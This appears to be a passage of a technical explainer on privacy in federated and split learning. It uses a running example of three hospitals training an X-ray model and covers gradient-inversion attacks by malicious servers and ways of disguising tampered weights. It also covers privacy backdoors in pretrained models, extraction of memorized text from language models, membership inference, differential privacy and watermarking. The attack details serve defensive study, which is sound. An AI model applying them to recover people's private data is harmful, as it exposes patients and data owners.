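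Suppose a batch contains the two-pixel scans (2, 5) and (4, 1), with average brightness 3.5 and 2.5. A neuron with a threshold of 2 responds to both, and its weight and bias gradients are (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4. A neuron with a threshold of 3 responds only to the brighter scan, and its gradients are (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0.4, 0.1) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives (4, 1), the darker scan. The subtraction works only if a scan has the same sensitivity in both neurons, which the server ensures by giving them identical outgoing weights.

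Fowl and colleagues put a layer with 128 bins in front of an ordinary image network and recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. More bins recover more images but make the layer larger. To recover only one image, a server can use two bins, one of them very narrow, which adds about 1% to the model's parameters. Fowl and colleagues recovered a single photograph this way from a batch of 16,384. They calculated that exactly one image falls into a well-chosen narrow bin in about a quarter of batches, whatever the batch size. A variant with a different activation function also worked when the participant split 64 photographs over eight local steps, and about 70% of the images were still identifiable.

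To place the thresholds well, the server needs a rough estimate of how brightness varies in the hospitals' data. Diana and colleagues removed this requirement by searching over several rounds. Their server starts with wide bins and keeps halving every bin that is not empty. The attack recovered complete batches of up to 4,096 records, but the participant had to compute its gradient on the same full set of records in each round.

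The 2025 search cannot distinguish a bin that holds one record from a bin that holds several. It stops when the bins reach a chosen width, so it returns two records closer together than that as a mixture, as if they were one record. A person would notice a mixture of two photographs but could mistake a mixture of two patients' blood tests for a third patient's results.

Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, added a test that certifies each reconstruction. The server changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes every record's sensitivity. If a bin contains only (2, 5), its weight gradient might be (0.6, 1.5) in one round and (0.4, 1.0) in the next, both multiples of (2, 5). If the bin also contains (4, 1), the gradient might go from (1.0, 1.6) to (1.2, 1.2), which points in a different direction, so the server has to divide the bin further.

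In a test on 2,048 census records from California, this attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, including the income the model was meant to predict, and certified them all in the twelfth. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even with the ideal stopping width. After four rounds, the 2025 attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not have told them apart. These results weaken the common belief that tabular data is safer than images. They apply to fully connected networks, which are common for tabular data, and the main experiments used one exact gradient per round.

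### Attacking convolutional models

An X-ray model usually has no fully connected layer at the start, and the hospitals might reject an extra one. Wen and colleagues' attack changes only the last layer, which every classifier has. To expose a scan with a tumor, the company sets the last layer so that only the tumor logit depends on the scan, and raises the biases for the other answers until the model gives every scan a 0.1% probability of a tumor. Errors can then reach the earlier layers only through the tumor logit. The error there is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999 for a scan with a tumor and 0.001 for any other scan, so a tumor scan contributes about 1,000 times as much to the gradient. If the batch contains only one tumor scan, almost all of the gradient comes from it.

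If there are several tumor scans, the server picks one number in the hidden state and a cutoff. It makes the model confidently right about tumor scans whose number is above the cutoff, which then contribute almost nothing, and confidently wrong about those below it. If the server knows how that number is distributed, it has at least a 37% chance of isolating one scan. If hospitals take part in every round, the server can adjust the cutoff repeatedly. Wen and colleagues found suitable numbers more easily in later rounds, so being late in training does not protect the hospitals.

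This attack isolates one scan's gradient from a batch of any size, but the server must still search for an image that fits the gradient. When Gong and colleagues tested it on a small convolutional network, the recovered images had a PSNR of only 12 to 13. A stronger search, such as FedLeak, might recover more accurate images from the same gradient.

ARES, the attack that Gong and colleagues published in March 2026, recovers many images at once without changing the architecture. It sets up bins in a fully connected layer that the network already has near its end. The bins reveal the activations, the numbers that enter this layer for each image, and the server then has to work back to the image. The ReLUs have erased some of the information, so there may be fewer useful activations than pixels. But photographs compress well, because a small number of wave patterns account for most of what they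 show. The server therefore looks for a short list of patterns that explains the activations:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \lVert \alpha \rVert_1 + \lVert h - \mu(A\alpha + b) \rVert_2$$

$h$ is the list of activations, and $\alpha$ contains the strength of each pattern. $A$ and $b$ describe how the first layer transforms the patterns, and $\mu$ roughly corrects for the ReLUs. The first term favors using few patterns, and the second measures how badly they fit $h$.

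The table gives the average PSNR on ImageNet photographs for a four-layer convolutional network. For the bins attack, Gong and colleagues set the convolutional layers to pass images through.

| Attack | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedLeak (passive) | 19.1 | 19.0 | No recognizable images |
| Trap weights | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Bins | 16.6 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| ARES | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |

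A PSNR of 41.6 corresponds to a typical error of less than 1% per pixel. ARES also reached 37.7 on batches of 256 photographs of skin lesions. Its advantage was smaller under FedAvg, where its PSNR was about twice that of the bins attack on batches of eight. The network was also much shallower than a modern X-ray model.

### Getting one hospital's update out of the sum

Bins still work when the server sees only the sum of many updates, because that sum is like the update from one large batch. Fowl and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation then only shuffles the data, hiding which hospital each scan came from.

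The server can learn that too by sending different models to different hospitals. Suppose the updates from hospitals A, B and C for one weight would be 5, 7 and 9. The server sends C the normal model. It sends A and B a version in which the neuron that uses this weight never switches on, so their gradient for the weight is zero. The masks cancel as designed, and the sum is 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, which is C's update. Pasquini and colleagues recovered individual updates exactly this way. Boenisch and colleagues suggest also sending the victim trap weights, so that the exposed update reveals individual scans.

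LOKI, a 2024 attack, gives each participant a different set of active convolutional filters, so their gradients end up in different parts of the sum. Gong and colleagues combined LOKI with ARES. With ten participants and 640 images in total, they recovered images with an average PSNR of 51.9 despite secure aggregation.

### Models that store their training data

The server usually supplies the training program as well as the weights. *FedCVESA* (2026) describes a server that adds a term to the program's loss. As the victim trains, this term gradually encodes chosen examples from the victim's data in certain weights. The server keeps those weights out of the averaging, so other participants' updates do not overwrite them, and later reads the examples from the joint model.

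An attacker can also alter the model before training begins. Developers often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that someone who tampers with the pretrained weights can later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. The method works on several kinds of models, including transformers.

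Training stores the scan in the model's weights. If a neuron responds to the scan (2, 5) with gradients of (0.6, 1.5) for its weights and 0.3 for its bias, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.06, −0.15) and the bias by −0.03. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives the scan. The attacker designs the neuron to switch off after this step so that later examples do not overwrite the scan. The attacker knows the original weights and needs only the fine-tuned ones to calculate the changes. Any of the three hospitals, or a thief who copied the file, would have the fine-tuned weights.

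*Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) describes a less ambitious kind of tampering, which makes a fine-tuned model reveal more reliably whether a given record was in its training data.

### Would the hospitals notice?

Guo and colleagues consider attacks with altered models impractical because participants can easily detect them. Researchers who design these attacks often make the same criticism of one another's work. For example, Boenisch and colleagues call the changes made by the teams of Fowl, Pasquini and Wen easy to notice. The experimental settings mostly support this criticism.

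| Attack | What an inspection could find |
|---|---|
| Trap weights | Negative weights consistently larger than positive ones; many neurons that respond to only one scan |
| Bins | An unexpected layer whose neurons have identical weights |
| Magnification | A last layer made up mostly of zeros |
| 2025 search | A bias of 10³⁰ in the last layer |
| Certified search | Identical weights in every first-layer neuron; only positive weights after that |
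| ARES | Identical neurons in one layer; convolutional filters that copy their input |
| Inconsistent models | Different weights at different hospitals |

Some of these signs are easy to disguise. Fowl and colleagues note that a server can shuffle the bins and mix in ordinary neurons. It can also let the extra layer train normally and insert the malicious weights for a single round. *No More Guessing* describes how to replace the all-positive weights with a more realistic mixture.

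Garov and colleagues tried to leave no visible signs of the attack in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023). Their server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder. The model amplifies one image's gradient in a form that only the decoder can read, so the image does not stand out to a participant who inspects the gradient. To train the model and decoder, the server needs its own data similar to the participants', which a company without X-rays might lack.

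Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, also doubt that a fully compromised server is realistic. They instead study a malicious participant that sends manipulated updates to reconstruct the other participants' data from the joint model. In some tests, defenses meant to filter out bad updates or add noise improved the reconstructed images by 10 to 15%. Hospitals could not detect this participant by comparing their models, because they would all receive the same one.

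### Checks before training

Guo and colleagues advise participants to check both the architecture and the weights each time they receive a model. Comparing the architecture with the agreed design would reveal an inserted layer, but not altered weights. The hospitals could also test each model on scans they had set aside. A model that never predicts tumors would do badly on this test, although in the first round an unaltered model with random weights would do no better.

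To detect whether the company has sent them different models, the hospitals can each compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. They must compare checksums over a channel the company does not control. Wen and colleagues suggest that participants instead average the models they receive before training, so that everyone uses the same one. Neither method helps if the company sends the same malicious model to everyone. A checksum from the original developer can likewise reveal that someone has modified a downloaded model, but not that the developer corrupted it.

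Three hospitals could take the choice of weights away from the company by sending their masked updates to one another as well as to the server. Each could then add up the updates and calculate the next model itself. This would reveal nothing new, because a hospital can already work out the sum from the change in the joint weights. The hospitals would still need to review the training program and agree on the starting weights, which they could generate from a random seed that all three help to choose.

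## Limiting what the trained model itself reveals

Even if the three hospitals hid every update, each would still hold the finished X-ray model, and an outsider might steal it. Training can leave traces of the data in the weights, so a thief may also get information about patients.

Language models show this most clearly because they can recite text they have memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time, so a high probability for a long passage almost always means the model has memorized it. Most of the models had not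 memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. An attacker does not always need the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got four commercial models to reproduce varying amounts of text through their interfaces, in some cases almost a whole book.

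Developers often delete repeated texts before training to reduce memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) report in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that this misses near-copies, which can each contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Hospital records may contain many near-copies, for example when a doctor reuses most of a patient's last report.

A thief who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also learn what kind of data changed them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched a large public collection for the texts that best matched the change. A news classifier trained on these texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random texts and 88% for expert-level training. The method finds public texts that have a similar effect in training to the original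 data, so it would not recover a patient's private record.

### Testing for a single record

An X-ray classifier returns diagnoses instead of scans, so the hospitals have more reason to worry about membership inference. The simple version looks for an unusually low loss, but easy scans can have low losses even if they weren't in the training data. A stronger attack, LiRA, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the scan and some without it. Suppose the hospitals' model has a loss of 0.21 on the scan. If the reference models have losses of about 0.2 when they trained on the scan and 0.5 when they did not, the scan was probably in the hospitals' training data. If both groups have losses of about 0.2, the scan is just easy, and its loss doesn't indicate whether the hospitals' model trained on it.

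Researchers usually score these attacks by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. When a model had gone through its data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC stayed below 0.7. But for a model with 44 million parameters, going through half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Hospitals normally train on the same scans many times, so their model is closer to the one that repeated its data.

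The attack needs the model's loss on the record, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, similar data and enough computing power for many training runs. Those runs take a great deal of computing power for a large language model but little for a small X-ray model, and hospital A would have everything else the attack needs.

Weaker attacks skip the reference models and often do no better than guessing. Several earlier papers reported AUCs of about 0.8 for such attacks, but they used texts written after the model's training as their examples of text the model had not trained on. Hayes and colleagues point out that newer texts differ in other ways, so the attacks may only have been distinguishing new text from old.

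An attack with a respectable AUC can also identify few training records when false positives must be rare. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a test based on the tokens that are hardest for a model to predict. On clinical text, the test reached an AUC of 0.774 against Llama 3.1 70B. But when at most 1% of records outside the training data could be wrongly flagged, it identified only 6.6% of the training records, while a rival method identified 12.2%.

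The risk that a medical model reveals its training data depends heavily on how much data it learned from. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to continue patients' medical histories, after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Nothing in the history can predict that label, so a model that does better than chance must have memorized something about the patient. With 1,000 patients and deliberate overtraining, the AUC for recovering the labels was 1.000. With 228,508 patients it was 0.549, and that model was no more likely to reveal a depression diagnosis for patients it had trained on than for others.

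Averages like these can hide serious risks to individuals. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports that membership attacks on diagnostic models succeeded almost every time for some patients, even when the average success rate across all patients was close to guessing. Larger models exposed more patients this way, and underrepresented groups were at higher risk.

### What differential privacy promises

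Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can change the result of a calculation. Let $D$ be the hospitals' scans and $D'$ the same collection without one scan. A training method $M$ that includes some randomness satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

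and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. In the pure version, $\delta$ is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and some kind of model would result 2% of the time without the scan, it can result at most 5.4% of the time with it.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the finished model. An observer who starts with a probability $p$ that the scan was in the training data can end with at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{1 - p + e^{\varepsilon}p}$$

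| ε | Highest certainty for an observer who starts at 50% | Highest certainty for an observer who starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 23% |

A positive $\delta$ allows some chance that these limits fail, so developers set it very low, such as one in 10 billion. The limits hold whatever the observer already knows and whatever attacks people invent later, even if a thief has all the weights.

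The guarantee does not hide patterns that the model would have learned without the scan. If pneumonia is common among C's patients, an observer may still infer this from the model. The guarantee is also weaker for a patient with several scans, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each scan becomes 5 for a patient with five scans, which raises the limit from 73% to 99.3%. Hospitals can avoid this by treating all of a patient's scans as one record.

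### Clipping, noise and a running total

The standard training method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The computer calculates a separate gradient for each scan in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the sum and divides by the number of scans.
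4. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training stops when the total reaches the agreed limit.

For a batch of $L$ scans with gradients $g_i$, the third step gives

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathrm{clip}(g_i, C) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The last term is noise drawn from a bell curve, with a typical size of $\sigma C$ in each entry, where $\sigma$ is called the noise multiplier.

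The two-pixel scans (2, 5) and (4, 1) had gradients of (0.6, 1.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) for a neuron's two weights and bias. Their lengths are 1.64 and 0.42. If $C$ is 1, clipping shrinks the first to (0.37, 0.91, 0.18) and leaves the second unchanged, so they add up to (0.77, 1.01, 0.28). With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise might be (−0.7, 0.4, 0.9), which makes the sum (0.07, 1.41, 1.18). This noise is nearly as large as the sum of the two clipped gradients. It would be the same size for 10,000 scans, but its effect on the average would be 5,000 times smaller, so private training works best with very large batches.

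To keep the running total, developers often use a measure called zCDP, written $\rho$. If every record takes part in every step, each step costs $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so doubling the noise cuts the cost to a quarter. The costs add up over the steps, and a standard formula converts the total to $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

A hundred steps with a noise multiplier of 7 give a total privacy loss of 100/98, or about 1.02. With a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, that gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.9. The loss is lower if each step uses a secret random sample of the records, because any one record is usually absent from the sample.

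### Who adds the noise

If the server adds the noise, the finished model is safe to share with participants and customers, but the server sees the exact updates first. With secure aggregation, the server sees only their exact sum, but the hospitals still have to trust it to add the noise.

Each participant can instead add noise before sending anything. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for phones that fine-tune a language model together. Each phone clips its LoRA tables and adds noise to them, so the server never sees an exact update, but the noise accumulates in the sum. If the sum needs noise of size 6 and the three hospitals each add that much separately, the total is 6 × √3, or about 10.4. With 6,500 phones, it is about 484.

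With masks, the hospitals can split the noise between them. Each adds noise of size 6/√3, or about 3.5, and the server sees only the sum, which contains noise of size 6. Daly and colleagues report that Google's older system combined secure aggregation with shared noise of this kind. But if hospitals A and B collude with the server and tell it what noise they added, only C's noise still protects C's patients, and the privacy loss $\rho$ is three times as high. To be safe against two colluding hospitals, each hospital would have to add the full 6, which removes the advantage of splitting the noise.

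### Noise against gradient inversion

Noise that a hospital adds to its update before sending it also makes it harder for the server to reconstruct scans from the update. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays with five attacks and measured how similar each reconstruction was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

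| Defense | Model's accuracy | Similarity under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Smaller noise | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| Noise four times larger | 85.0% | 0.28 |
| Noise at right angles to the gradient | 89.3% | 0.11 |

The smaller amount of noise lowered the model's accuracy by about six percentage points and gave little protection. Ren and Zhang did not state an $\varepsilon$ for either level of noise. They also used an activation function that makes networks easier to attack, so the figures may overstate the danger to an ordinary model.

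The last row is their own method, which adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that training still moves in the right direction. The method cannot give the same differential privacy as ordinary noise, although they present a proof that it does if no single example's gradient is much larger than the average gradient. If the true gradient is (3, 0), the noise can change only the second number, so the hospital might send (3, 10). An attacker who suspects that the gradient was either (3, 0) or (2, 0) can rule out (2, 0), because the first number would then be 2. The method resisted the attacks they tried, but it does not limit what a better attack could learn.

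### Google's keyboard

Google uses differential privacy for the models that suggest words on its Android keyboard, Gboard. The protection covers everything a phone contributes, however many messages its owner has typed. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first model with a formal guarantee dates from February 2022. It predicted the next word in Spanish and had a $\rho$ of 0.81.

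*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty later models. Phones take part only when they are charging and have a suitable connection, so Google could not rely on random sampling to reduce the privacy loss. It instead added noise to the running total of all updates, a method that works best if each phone contributes rarely, at widely spaced times. A timer on each phone kept it from contributing again too soon. Each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, with a noise multiplier of 7.

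For seven models that rank suggestions during typing, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 5.13 to 9.56, with a $\delta$ of one in 10 billion. The Russian model had the strongest guarantee, with about 6.6 million phones available for training. The model for Portugal had the weakest, with about 830,000 phones available, and each phone could contribute up to seven times in 430 rounds.

The noise did little harm to these models. When a private model replaced one trained without noise in US English, users picked next-word suggestions 0.39% less often, but accuracy was 0.11% higher. The models were small, with at most 6.4 million parameters, and Google first trained them on public web pages, so they had less to learn from private messages.

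In 2026, Daly and colleagues reported a $\rho$ of 0.215 for a new English model, a third of the 0.641 for the model then in use. By the formula above, that lowers $\varepsilon$ from about 8.3 to about 4.7 at the same $\delta$ as before. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed words stayed about the same. The new system collects the phones' data before training begins, so it can space out their contributions evenly. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds, the most times any phone contributed was three under the new system and eight under the old one.

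### Why three hospitals are too few

The hospitals could ask for the same kind of protection, so that nobody could tell from the model whether C had taken part. This would also hide the make-up of C's patient population. But the model would then have to be nearly the same without hospital A, which holds 60% of the scans.

The table shows the noise in one round, assuming a noise multiplier of 7 in each case and an X-ray model with 25 million weights. The comparison is rough because Google's method spreads noise over the rounds differently. All sizes are multiples of $C$, the greatest length that clipping allows for one contribution.

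| What the noise protects | Contributions per round | Noise in each weight of the average | Length of all the noise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phone (keyboard model with 6.4 million weights) | 6,500 | 0.0011 | 2.7 |
| One scan, if all the hospitals use every scan | 10,000 | 0.0007 | 3.5 |
| One hospital | 3 | 2.3 | 11,700 |

The average update has a length of at most 1 on this scale. Noise about three times as long can still allow useful training, because it points in random directions and partly cancels out over many rounds, but with noise 11,700 times as long the model would learn nothing. If the hospitals reduced the noise in each weight to the keyboard's level, $\varepsilon$ would be almost 50,000 after a single round.

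The hospitals can therefore protect a scan or a patient with an acceptable loss of accuracy, but not a whole hospital. They would do best to add the noise jointly, because if C added noise alone, it would have only 1,000 scans to offset it. *HIV-PrivFed*, which presents a system for predicting HIV risk across clinics, similarly warns that the loss of accuracy matters most when sites have small or unbalanced groups of patients.

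### A language model trained with noise

Google also trained VaultGemma, a general language model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start. It was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as the much larger Gemma 2 27B. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in 9 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used batches of about 518,000 sequences. In its announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Google Research says that noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

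The table compares the model's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, which had no such protection, and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is a newer generation, so the noise may not account for the whole gap. The large loss on TriviaQA makes sense, because a model that can learn very little from any one sequence will do poorly on facts that appear in only a few. The same limit should prevent memorization. The team gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and did not detect any memorized continuations, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized some.

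The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 14, which would allow an attacker to be nearly certain that the document was in the training data. The protection is even weaker for someone whose address appears on a hundred web pages.

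When VaultGemma came out in 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, according to Google Research. No larger one seems to have followed.

### What a large ε is worth

One objection to these deployments is that their privacy guarantees are very weak. With an $\varepsilon$ of 9.56, an observer who was initially 50% sure that a particular phone had contributed to the Portuguese model could become 99.99% sure.

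The guarantee is more useful against an observer who starts with little idea of the answer. Suppose a patient's record contains a random nine-digit number. Someone who has never seen the record has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and a $\delta$ of zero, the trained model can raise that chance by a factor of at most 2,981, to about three in a million. A large $\varepsilon$ can therefore rule out the recovery of long secrets while allowing almost perfect membership inference.

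Defenders also reply that real attacks achieve far less than the formula allows. The formula has to cover the most exposed record and an attacker who knows every other record. Many proofs assume that the attacker sees the model after every training step, while a thief usually gets only the final weights. VaultGemma's memorization test fits this argument, since an $\varepsilon$ of 2 would not by itself rule out every memorized passage.

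But measurements only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models, it clearly beat guessing, which weaker attacks had often failed to do. Stibbe and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.549 on a medical model trained without noise, so a low average in a private model doesn't prove that the noise was responsible. Even when the average is low, an attacker can still identify some patients almost every time. To justify a large $\varepsilon$ with measurements, the hospitals need to run a strong attack on each patient's data separately and look at the worst results.

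## Dividing the model between the parties

Differential privacy limits what the X-ray model reveals about patients, but it does not stop hospital A from keeping a copy of the weights and selling it. The hospitals can mark each copy to help trace a leak, or divide the model so that no hospital ever has all of it.

### Marking each copy

Owners can hide a watermark in the model and later look for it in a suspicious copy. *FedTracker* (2022) uses one watermark to prove that a model came from the group, and adds a different fingerprint to each participant's copy. If the group finds a stolen model, it extracts the fingerprint and checks which participant's is most similar.

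The pattern can be as simple as the signs of certain weights. In *FedCIP* (2023), a positive weight counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, and eight participants with 10 bits each produce an 80-bit watermark. An unrelated model would match about 40 bits by chance. If the signs were coin tosses, it would match 70 or more only about once in 600 billion cases, so a thief who changed ten bits would still leave strong evidence.

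Reading the signs requires access to the stolen weights, which a thief may keep on a private server. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) avoids this by giving each participant a version of the model that responds differently to certain test inputs, so the group can identify the leaker by querying the stolen model. For participants who pass a model along without a central server, *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) has each of them add a mark in turn. If A passes the model to B, a stolen copy with A's mark but not B's identifies A as the leaker.

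It is much less certain that these marks survive a determined thief. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) considers attacks by one participant and by several who collude. If A and B collude, they can compare their copies and find every weight that differs. If a fingerprint raises a weight by 0.02 in A's copy and lowers it by 0.02 in B's, averaging the copies cancels both changes. A thief could also distill the stolen model into a new one, whose weights would not carry those changes. Watermarks are therefore most useful against a thief who makes little effort to remove them.

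Fingerprints also make it harder to catch a malicious server by comparing checksums, because fingerprinted copies differ by design. If the company sent C weights that exposed C's scans, it could say the difference was C's fingerprint.

### Split learning

Split learning cuts the model between two layers. The hospitals hold the layers before the cut and the company's server holds the rest. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, describe the procedure:

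1. Hospital A runs a batch of scans through its layers and sends the resulting numbers, known as smashed data, to the server.
2. The server runs these numbers through the remaining layers, compares the answers with the correct diagnoses and calculates the loss.
3. The server updates its own layers and sends back the gradient for the smashed data, which shows how each number should change to lower the loss.
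4. Hospital A uses this gradient to update its own layers.
5. After one or more batches, A passes its layers to hospital B, which continues the training.

In this version, the server needs the diagnoses. In the U-shaped version, the hospitals also keep the last layers and calculate the loss themselves, so the diagnoses stay with them.

No hospital can run the finished model alone, but the company holds nearly all of it. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) tested U-shaped training on ResNet-18, a common image network, and in one setup the server held 99.9% of the 11.2 million weights. If all the hospitals use the same first and last layers, the company can complete its copy by colluding with just one hospital.

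A data owner may also be able to copy the part of the model it never receives. *VeilTune* (2026) tests three protocols, one of which uses split learning, that let a data owner fine-tune a model while the model owner's LoRA add-on stays hidden. All three reveal some numbers that depend on the add-on and on inputs the data owner supplied, so the data owner can treat these numbers as answers to queries and train a copy on them. Revealing fewer numbers makes each answer less informative but doesn't stop the data owner from collecting answers.

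Split learning can require less communication than federated learning when the network is large, but not always when it is small. Cihangiroglu and colleagues calculate that five participants training ResNet-18 on 50,000 small photographs, with 100 passes through the data, would exchange over 150 GB in split learning. FedAvg with one exchange per pass would take about 45 GB.

### Turning smashed data back into scans

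The hospitals update their layers using whatever gradient the server sends, and Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can exploit this to reconstruct the scans from the smashed data. The server does not need to know the design of those layers, but it does need public images similar to the hospitals' scans.

It trains a pilot network that turns public images into lists of numbers, and a decoder that turns the lists back into images. At first, the decoder cannot read A's smashed data, because A's layers encode images differently. The server therefore trains a third network, the discriminator $D$, to tell the pilot's output from A's. Instead of the gradient for diagnosing X-rays, it sends A the gradient of

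$$L_f = \log(1 - D(f(x)))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the smashed data for scan $x$, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the data came from the pilot. If that probability rises from 10% to 90%, the loss falls from about −0.1 to −2.3, so A's layers learn to imitate the pilot as they are trained to minimize the loss. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish A's smashed data from the pilot's output, the server runs A's data through the decoder. The loss does not force both networks to encode a given scan in the same way, but in the experiments they did so closely enough for accurate reconstructions.

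The attack reconstructed handwritten digits after about 1,000 training steps and faces after about 3,000. Giving the participant more layers mostly slowed the attack. It still worked when the public faces came from a different collection, or when the public digits did not include the digit under attack. It also gave consistent results on photographs of skin lesions. Another version inferred gender from photographs of faces with over 90% accuracy. The server's operator can also see which hospital sent each scan, because the server processes smashed data separately instead of adding it together.

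In one proposed defense, the hospitals add a penalty to the loss when the smashed data depends too closely on the scan. Pasquini and colleagues found that this does not stop the attack, because the server controls the competing gradient and can make it larger. Hospitals that rely on the server for progress reports would not notice that it had stopped training the agreed model. A hospital that calculates the loss itself might notice, though the attack also works in the U-shaped version.

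A server can also reconstruct inputs without tampering. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists 12 reconstruction attacks, nine of them passive. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) introduced one in which the server trains an imitation of the participant's layers and a matching decoder. The attack worked best when the participant held few layers.

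Cihangiroglu and colleagues try to make the smashed data less informative by sending fewer numbers. Suppose a hospital's layers produce two numbers, and the hospital sends only 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Then (3, 1) and (1, 2.5) both become 2.6, so the server cannot tell which pair the layers produced. Their method, LightSplit, uses fixed random combinations to reduce 4,096 numbers to between 128 and 512. It also trains the hospital's layers to produce similar numbers for scans with the same diagnosis. In their tests, it made passive attacks up to seven times less effective while keeping 97.3% of the original accuracy.

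They offer no formal guarantee, and the server knows how LightSplit combines the numbers. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) instead has the data holder obscure its smashed data with random values it keeps secret. Both defenses address a server that follows the protocol, so hospitals may not be safe from one that steers their layers. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, reviewed a wider range of defenses, including cryptographic ones, and still found security gaps.

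### When the parties hold different facts about the same people

Suppose a hospital has X-rays, and a cancer registry knows which of those patients later developed cancer. Training a model on both is called vertical federated learning. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works with split learning. The parties first use a cryptographic protocol to find the patients they have in common. The hospital then runs the model's first layers on the scans, and the registry runs the rest and calculates the loss. The registry's secret is the label, which records whether a patient developed cancer.

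The gradient that the registry sends back for each patient can reveal it:

$$g = (p - y)\,\nabla h$$

Here $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the patient has cancer, $y$ is 1 if the patient developed it and 0 otherwise, and $\nabla h$ measures how the registry's layers respond to changes in the smashed data. If $p$ is 10%, the factor $p - y$ is 0.1 for a healthy patient and −0.9 for one with cancer. If $\nabla h$ is similar for both patients, the cancer patient's gradient is about nine times as long and points in roughly the opposite direction.

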